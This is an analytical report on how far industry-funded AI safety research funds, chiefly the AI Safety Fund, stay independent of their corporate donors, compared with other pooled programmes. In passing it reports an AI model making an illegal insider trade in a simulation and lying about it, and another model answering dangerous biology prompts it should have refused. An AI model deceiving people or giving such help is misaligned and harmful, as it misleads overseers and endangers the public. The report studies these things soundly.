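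The known grant winners don't seem especially friendly to the companies. One of them, Apollo Research, had published a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, made an illegal insider trade in a simulation and then lied about it. Meridian included that paper on its biosecurity reading list. However, a list of winners can't show whether the fund rejected applicants who might have caused the companies more trouble.

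Nemesys Insights is a more complicated case because it built a bacterial benchmark with the fund's money and also tested Nova Premier, one of Amazon's models. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts on biology and had three experts score each response. The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's critical threshold for biological threats.

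No one has reported that the fund paid for that test, and Amazon is not one of its donors. But Amazon appoints a director of the Forum, and the Forum gave Nemesys a second grant about four months after the paper came out. An unfavourable result about a member's model evidently didn't disqualify Nemesys. Still, a small research firm may test an AI company's model one month and apply for a grant from that company's trade association the next, which gives it an obvious reason to stay on good terms with both.

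### Control over access

Most grantees test released models through ordinary accounts, which the companies can close. The donors do not promise in any of the three calls to leave grantees' accounts open if tests break the usual terms of use, as red-teaming often does. Longpre and colleagues proposed such a promise for all good-faith researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and the donors could easily have made it a condition of their own fund.

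Companies can also influence research by granting more access than usual. The best example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial that the Forum supported directly rather than through the AI Safety Fund. Participants used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The researchers thanked staff at all six companies on the Forum's board for help with the study's design and operations.

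Switching off the safety filters made the experiment better, because with them on, a failure in the laboratory might only have shown that the filters worked. But ordinary customers can't normally switch off a company's filters, so researchers depend on the company's goodwill for this access. A researcher who will need the same access for her next study has a reason to avoid annoying the company, even if nobody there ever asks her to.

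### Control over publication

The fund's published rules favour openness, but none of the calls specifies who decides whether a grantee can publish a result that the fund thinks is too dangerous.

The most hazardous findings are often the most embarrassing for the company whose model was tested. If a team discovers that a popular model gives good advice on growing a pathogen, there is good reason to delay the paper until the company fixes the problem. The company would also want the delay to protect its reputation. An outsider who sees only the delay can't tell which reason was decisive, so it matters a lot who decides when to publish.

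The fund's two known benchmarks were restricted to different degrees. In its June 2025 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers could obtain the virology benchmark, which has 322 questions. The bacterial benchmark, which has about 1,000 prompts, was being reviewed for hazards, but the Forum did not say by whom.

The Forum left the decision to release the laboratory trial's results to an "independent advisory board". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which is almost certainly the same study, reports that the board authorised publication and that the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, was one of the ten members.

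A board that includes Meserole, the head of the industry's trade association, isn't independent in the usual sense, even though the funders' two representatives could not have outvoted the other eight members and nothing suggests that they tried to suppress anything. Meserole could have advised the board without being a member. If the fund's own hazard reviews work the same way, the Forum should say so.

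### The argument for closeness

When the Forum took over the fund, a notice presented its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. The notice is preserved in an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund website, which is weaker evidence of the exact wording than the original. It did not explain whose "emerging AI safety priorities" the Forum would follow. Further down, the same page still described the fund as "independently administered by Meridian".

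The fund's closeness to the companies has benefits. Companies know which dangers their unreleased models are close to posing, so they can direct money towards tests that will matter in a year. An outside funder without this knowledge might pay for a benchmark that is too easy for the next generation of models, or one that a company has already built in private.

The fund's closeness to the companies also makes them more likely to use the results. A slightly compromised test that every company runs before a release may do more for safety than a fully independent one that no company runs. Companies are more likely to adopt a test if their own engineers helped to specify it and trust the people who built it. If a grantee finds a serious weakness, the Forum can tell the right people at several companies within days.

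The trial's funders commented on aspects of the study but had no authority over its design or how the researchers carried it out. Companies could likewise advise the fund on topics, provide models and agree to run the finished tests while somebody else chose the grantees. The benefits of close ties to the companies justify giving their experts a large role as advisers, but not leaving the final decisions to an organisation that the companies govern. After Meridian's collapse, though, the Forum may simply have been the quickest option.

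### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on whether sponsors affect findings comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research. Their review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funders. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The data on harms were too sparse to show a difference.

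Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so careless methods don't explain the gap. Sponsors can influence results in ways those checks miss, such as by comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Companies may also choose to test the products most likely to succeed, in which case some of the gap isn't bias.

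There is good reason to look beyond a study's formal safeguards. The Forum's laboratory trial had excellent ones. The researchers registered their plan in advance, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the people who assessed the outcomes didn't know who had used AI. The main result was also reassuring for AI companies, since 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

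But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Nothing indicates that a funder caused this. The researchers report the problem openly, and their decision to use models without safety filters made an alarming result more likely. Still, a company that wanted reassurance would not need to falsify anything if it could get a test that was too hard or too short.

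The size of the effect in medicine can't be applied to the fund. A drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product and knows which result it wants. The fund's donors are rivals, and a benchmark that makes one of them look bad may make another look good. It's also unclear which results a company would prefer. A high score on a virology test suggests that a model is both dangerous and capable, and companies like to advertise capability. The medical evidence supports a general suspicion of sponsored research, but it doesn't show how much to discount a particular AI study.

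### The tobacco industry's research council

Competition between donors does less to protect a fund's independence when they all share an interest. In January 1954, soon after experiments on mice linked cigarette tar to cancer, American cigarette companies announced a jointly funded research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a board of respected outside scientists and gave grants to good universities. Much of the money went to sound research on the biology of disease that did little to settle whether smoking was a cause. This let the companies say for decades that they were funding research and that the question remained open.

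The council also funded some projects that industry lawyers, rather than scientists, had selected, partly to produce evidence for use in court and in public debates. Bero, Barnes and colleagues found this in internal documents from Brown & Williamson, a cigarette manufacturer, and reported it in *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (1995). The council closed under the industry's 1998 settlement with US states.

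The AI Safety Fund is structured like the council. Competing companies pool money, outside researchers do the work, and the companies can point to the fund as proof that they take the danger seriously. A finding that frontier models in general are unsafe to sell would also hurt all of the companies, because it could lead to strict regulation.

The fund's purpose looks very different from that of the research tobacco companies funded. Those companies denied the main danger and paid for research that mostly avoided it, whereas the AI companies say publicly that their models could be dangerous, and the fund pays people to measure how dangerous. The virology benchmark, on which models beat human experts, made the risk look more serious. Four philanthropic donors also publicly backed the fund, and at least one of them, Jaan Tallinn, has warned about the dangers of AI for years.

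The council's history is most useful for showing where problems might arise. Its outside scientists gave it credibility but did not control all of its spending. The Frontier Model Forum hasn't said whether the narrowly scoped projects it plans to fund next will go through the same review as the 11 second-round grants. There may be good reasons to fund urgent work quickly, but outsiders should watch the grants for these projects most closely.

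### Technology money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, argues that large technology companies, like tobacco companies, used academic funding to improve their public image, influence universities, shape research questions and find sympathetic academics. It finds that more than half of the AI faculty at four leading universities who disclosed their funding had received money from large technology companies.

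That figure shows how common industry money is, not how it affects research. The Abdallas did not measure whether funded academics reached friendlier conclusions than unfunded ones, as the Cochrane reviewers did for medicine. Such a comparison would be hard in AI because so many leading researchers have had some industry support. Companies also have the computing power and models that academics need, so a scientist may take their money for practical reasons and remain a harsh critic. The tobacco parallel also sounds more damning than the evidence allows, because cigarettes have no benefit comparable to those of a useful technology.

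The Abdallas' point about research questions applies to the fund better than their other points. A grant of nearly half a million dollars could lead a computer scientist to build a biosecurity benchmark instead of studying how AI companies make decisions, without anyone persuading her to change her results. Her benchmark may be honest and valuable, but if enough researchers make the same choice, the field will learn much more about what models can do than about whether their makers behave responsibly. With about a dozen grants a round, the fund can't have much of this effect on its own, but the companies' total spending on academic research could.

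### Whether anyone has documented interference

There seems to be no public report of a donor blocking a grant, changing a result or suppressing a paper the fund had supported. There also seems to be no study with acknowledged support from the fund that criticises a donor's conduct. The closest is the virology benchmark, which produced a worrying result about the companies' products. SecureBio published it while Meridian still ran the fund, so it is weak evidence of how the Forum would handle a similar result.

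The lack of complaints is some evidence that donors haven't tried to censor research. More than 100 teams applied in the second round, and academics are usually willing to criticise funders, so there is a fair chance that an attempt to censor a university's paper would have become known. Subtler influence would be harder to detect, because rejected applicants don't know who scored their proposals and nobody outside the fund can see which topics it considered and dropped. Researchers who hope for another grant may also keep their complaints to themselves.

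It is too early to judge the second round, because many grantees won't have published yet. The fund's independence will only really be tested if a grantee finds something that a Forum member badly wants to keep quiet. Until then, the Forum could settle some doubts by publishing the grant agreement and the conflict-of-interest policy on its website. Over 100 applicants had to confirm that they could accept the terms of both, so the documents can't contain much that needs to stay secret.

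## Other ways to pool company money for research

All four of the AI Safety Fund's corporate donors now back at least one other pooled research programme, and these programmes give donors different amounts of control. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from vehicle makers and the US government, has the best protection against donor influence. Its sponsors can't choose the studies or suppress the results. The nearest equivalent in AI is the UK-led Alignment Project, though its rules allow companies more influence.

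Ways of pooling company money for research differ in who pays, who sets the topics, who selects the projects, and who can stop publication. Even a large donor has little power over the research if it has no say in the last three.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a fund for research on aligning and controlling advanced AI, in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

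Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI, while Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business had backed the project from the start. The public backers include AI safety institutes in Canada and Australia and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Charities, including Schmidt Sciences, and venture investors also contribute. The institute specified only OpenAI's contribution in its announcement.

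The UK AI Security Institute sets the topics. Its *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The project therefore funds remedies, whereas the AI Safety Fund mostly pays to measure dangers. The project also accepts non-technical proposals that fit its priorities, including work on governance and policy.

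A board of outside experts guides the research focus. One of its seven members, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, but most are academics.

The first round drew over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's researchers shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. At most 7.5% of all applications succeeded, compared with about 59% of those shortlisted. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was £450,000.

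The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, and a Stanford team that wants to make the results of AI training more predictable. Neither project would have fitted the AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals very well.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes a sensible rule that the researcher who helps an applicant revise a proposal can't sit on the panel that assesses it, because people tend to favour work they have helped to write. A separate selection board makes the final decision.

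However, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also says each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. A company could use this to steer its money away from a project it disliked. No public evidence suggests that any company did, but the institute hasn't said which funders used the option.

One adviser may also have a conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, is on the advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the first grants. The institute had promised to consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications, and an adviser on research direction may have no part in choosing grant winners. Outsiders can ask about this case only because the institute publishes its advisers' names, and they can't run the same check on the AI Safety Fund.

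### What OpenAI's promise covers

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would let the Alignment Project fund more "already-vetted, high-quality projects" in that round and would not influence the existing selection process. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects.

The timing makes this believable. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, and the institute had planned to notify applicants by 19 November. OpenAI and the UK government announced the new money in February, after experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals. Extra money at that stage mostly funds lower-ranked proposals that have already been submitted.

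But the promise applies to only one round. If OpenAI contributed to another round, it would be a backer before anyone applied, and the rule that lets funders score proposals would presumably apply to it. Researchers might also choose their topics with OpenAI in mind. Permanently banning companies from scoring proposals would be a stronger safeguard than a promise about a single grant.

### Publication and the missing second round

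The weakest part of the Alignment Project's design is publication. The institute told applicants it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the project and the source of the money. For-profit companies may receive venture investment in exchange for shares, and their investors may want to keep commercial information private. The institute advised applicants to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results, but an academic with a critical finding would want to know them before applying.

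Government leadership evidently doesn't guarantee that a fund will run regular rounds. The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for summer 2026, but it doesn't seem to have opened. By mid-August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. The page gave no reason. The fund's 16 backers may have wanted to see results before they paid again, or the institute may have changed its priorities.

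### The multi-agent safety call

The Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org (Google's charitable arm) launched a $10 million funding call for research on interacting AI agents in 2026.

The funders decide on the awards. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, "the parties jointly supporting this funding call" will consider the applications. Schmidt Sciences manages the operations, and the guidelines don't mention a separate panel. Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents, can therefore help choose who studies the dangers of agents. Under the guidelines, a particular funder or group of funders would pay for each project, but the guidelines don't specify whether the funders vote together or each picks the projects it wants to pay for.

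The funders also set the topics. Three papers inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. It is reasonable to draw on their work, since these organisations did much of the early thinking about multi-agent risks. But a researcher who thinks all three papers missed the main danger has to convince the people who published them.

One of the selection criteria requires applicants to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, because of a failure in markets, coordination or incentives. This criterion is better than anything in the AI Safety Fund's calls. FutureHouse's benchmark of everyday biology tasks, for example, might have had trouble meeting it.

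A project's funder may add its own limits to the award, presumably including limits on publication, if both sides agree to them in writing. Schmidt Sciences usually leaves intellectual property with the researchers, but it pays for large projects through a series of one-year gifts, and each new gift depends on progress "among other factors". Paying in instalments limits the donor's losses, but it would also let a funder end a project it found inconvenient without having to block a paper.

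### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study how vehicle emissions affect health. The EPA needed evidence to justify limits on pollution, and the companies had to pay to meet those limits. The two sides had been disputing the science, and neither trusted research that the other had paid for.

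The Health Effects Institute typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the industry, according to its *HEI Sponsors*. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If the industry matched this, the institute had about $50 million for the period. In 2025 its main research programme had 19 corporate sponsors, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen.

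Balance matters because the sponsors want different things. A study that exaggerated or played down the harm from exhaust fumes would offend the sponsors who provide half the money. None of the AI Safety Fund's corporate donors has interests opposed to the others' in this way.

Other barriers also separate the sponsors from the research. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of the board. According to a Health Effects Institute presentation, the board then appoints two committees of scientists, and the sponsors have no right to approve the appointments. The Research Committee selects studies through open competition. HEI Energy, a newer branch with the same structure, also has its research committee write its calls for proposals.

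In an unusual precaution, a separate Review Committee examines the finished work, because the people who chose a study have a reason to hope it turns out well. The institute then publishes all results, positive and negative, with the reviewers' commentary. Sponsors can dispute a finding publicly but can't suppress it.

The Health Effects Institute also names the members of both committees. All 11 scientists on the Research Committee in 2025 worked at universities, according to the institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025).

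### The fight over fine particles

The institute's most famous test came from a dispute over other people's research. In the 1990s, the Harvard Six Cities study and a study using American Cancer Society data linked fine particles in the air to early death. The EPA relied on both studies when it set new air quality standards in 1997.

Inside Climate News reported that groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries led an effort to discredit the findings. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it refused to release the raw data. When Harvard researcher Douglas Dockery went to testify to Congress in 1997, he met protesters in white lab coats carrying signs that read, "Harvard, release the data!" They worked for an industry-backed group, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*.

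The Health Effects Institute commissioned a team under Daniel Krewski to reanalyse both studies. The team first audited a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It found two discrepancies among 250 dates of death in the Six Cities records. It then tested whether the results held under other statistical models and methods, according to the Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society*. The reanalysis, published in July 2000, confirmed the original findings.

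The result was awkward for the vehicle makers because it supported limits on pollution that their products help to cause. It suited the EPA, the institute's other main sponsor, so a determined sceptic could still suspect bias. But the critics had asked for the data to be checked, and once an institute partly funded by industry had done so, they could no longer plausibly say that Harvard was hiding a mistake.

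The reanalysis did not persuade everyone. A later study of the Cancer Society data disputed the link and accused the original researchers of using the data selectively. Good institutional design can make such objections harder to sustain, but it can't force hostile parties to agree.

### Programmes run by one company

A company can also make grants on its own instead of pooling money. In December 2023, less than two months after the AI Safety Fund was announced, OpenAI launched its Superalignment Fast Grants with support from Eric Schmidt. The programme offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A single company can move quickly, but this also applies to changes in its priorities. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that the programme was named after.

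In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases open-weight models, announced a smaller, more specialised programme that offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive tampering and the greatest risk a model could pose after its release. Applicants can also propose other topics.

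Research on some of these topics could produce bad news for the company. One topic is how easily an attacker can remove a model's safeguards, a serious question for anyone who gives models away. But the credits are worth about a tenth of an average second-round grant from the AI Safety Fund, and they can't be used to pay salaries. They probably cost the company less than their face value, and they bring researchers to its product.

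### What the designs cost in speed

Independent research takes time. The Health Effects Institute published the particle reanalysis three years after the 1997 protest. It was also slow in its early years. By 1986, six years after its founding, it had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million and had completed only four, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. This pace is tolerable for air pollution because the particles don't change much while scientists study them, but an AI model may be obsolete within a year or two.

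The separate review is worth keeping for major studies, such as a large laboratory trial. If companies want to use a benchmark next month and it contains nothing hazardous, a fund could publish it first and let the reviewers add their commentary later.

The Alignment Project suggests that careful selection doesn't have to be slow. It announced its winners 163 days after the first application deadline, about half the time the AI Safety Fund took, even though it handled roughly eight times as many applications in two stages. It still missed its November target. The multi-agent call closed on 8 August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn. Its funders can decide without consulting an outside panel, but five organisations still have to agree on a process.

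### Access to models

No pooled AI programme guarantees its grantees access to unreleased models. The Alignment Project, which comes closest, can offer cloud computing, API credits and regular help from the institute's researchers. Those researchers have priority access to leading models, but the institute doesn't promise to share that access with grantees.

A government body might negotiate such access more easily than a charity, because it can vet people and provide secure computers. The multi-agent call requires less of this access, since researchers can study many of its questions with groups of released or open-weight models.

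Harvard would not give confidential records to its critics, but Krewski's team audited them for the Health Effects Institute without exposing the participants. An AI fund that both companies and critics trusted might similarly examine an unreleased model, or the evidence behind a company's safety claims, and publish its conclusions without revealing the company's secrets.

Single-company programmes have the advantage here. Thinking Machines can let grantees retrain its models because it owns the service and doesn't need anyone else's permission. However, the grantees then depend on that company.

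### Why donors would pay

OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project suggests that companies do not necessarily give less when they have less control. OpenAI evidently did not require a board seat to give that much, and the grant is more than seven times its only known contribution to the AI Safety Fund. However, the company may have given the fund more than is publicly known, and it was much richer by 2026.

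OpenAI's explanation is that independent teams may find approaches that would not fit any one company's plans. A government-led fund also brings a company goodwill and a credible partner. These benefits cost little compared with what companies spend on AI development. The technology news site DIGIT called the whole £27 million "a rounding error" next to that spending.

Vehicle makers have supported the Health Effects Institute for over 45 years. They had a stronger motive than AI companies do, because a regulator was going to limit their emissions anyway and they benefited from evidence that the regulator would accept. US regulators have no comparable programme of limits on frontier models, so AI companies have less reason to pay for research they can't control, and they can stop paying whenever they like.

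Balanced funding also needs a government willing to pay its half. The EPA is still contributing to the institute's 2025 to 2030 plan, according to HigherGov, a database of US government awards, but a hostile administration could cut the money. Foundations could replace the government in an AI fund if they contributed as much as the companies and had an equal say in appointing the board. The AI Safety Fund already has four philanthropic donors, so it would mainly need to give them that say.

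The institute can publish everything because a study of exhaust fumes doesn't help anybody build a weapon. But an AI fund would need an independent committee to decide which hazardous details to withhold.

### The designs compared

In the table, "single-company programmes" describes the usual arrangement, and individual programmes may differ.

| Programme | Who pays | Who sets the topics | Who selects the projects | Who can stop publication |
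|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors | The companies chose the focus; it is unclear who chose the detailed topics | The Frontier Model Forum announced the latest awards; the reviewers are unknown | Unknown |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, charities and investors | UK AI Security Institute, with outside advisers | A selection board, though funders may add their own scores | Varies by funder and project |
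| Multi-agent safety call | Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org | The funders | The funders | Unclear; a project's funder may add limits if the grantee agrees |
| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers, in roughly equal parts | The institute and its committees | A Research Committee that sponsors don't appoint | No sponsor; the institute publishes all results |
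| Single-company programmes | The company | The company | The company | Depends on the company's terms |
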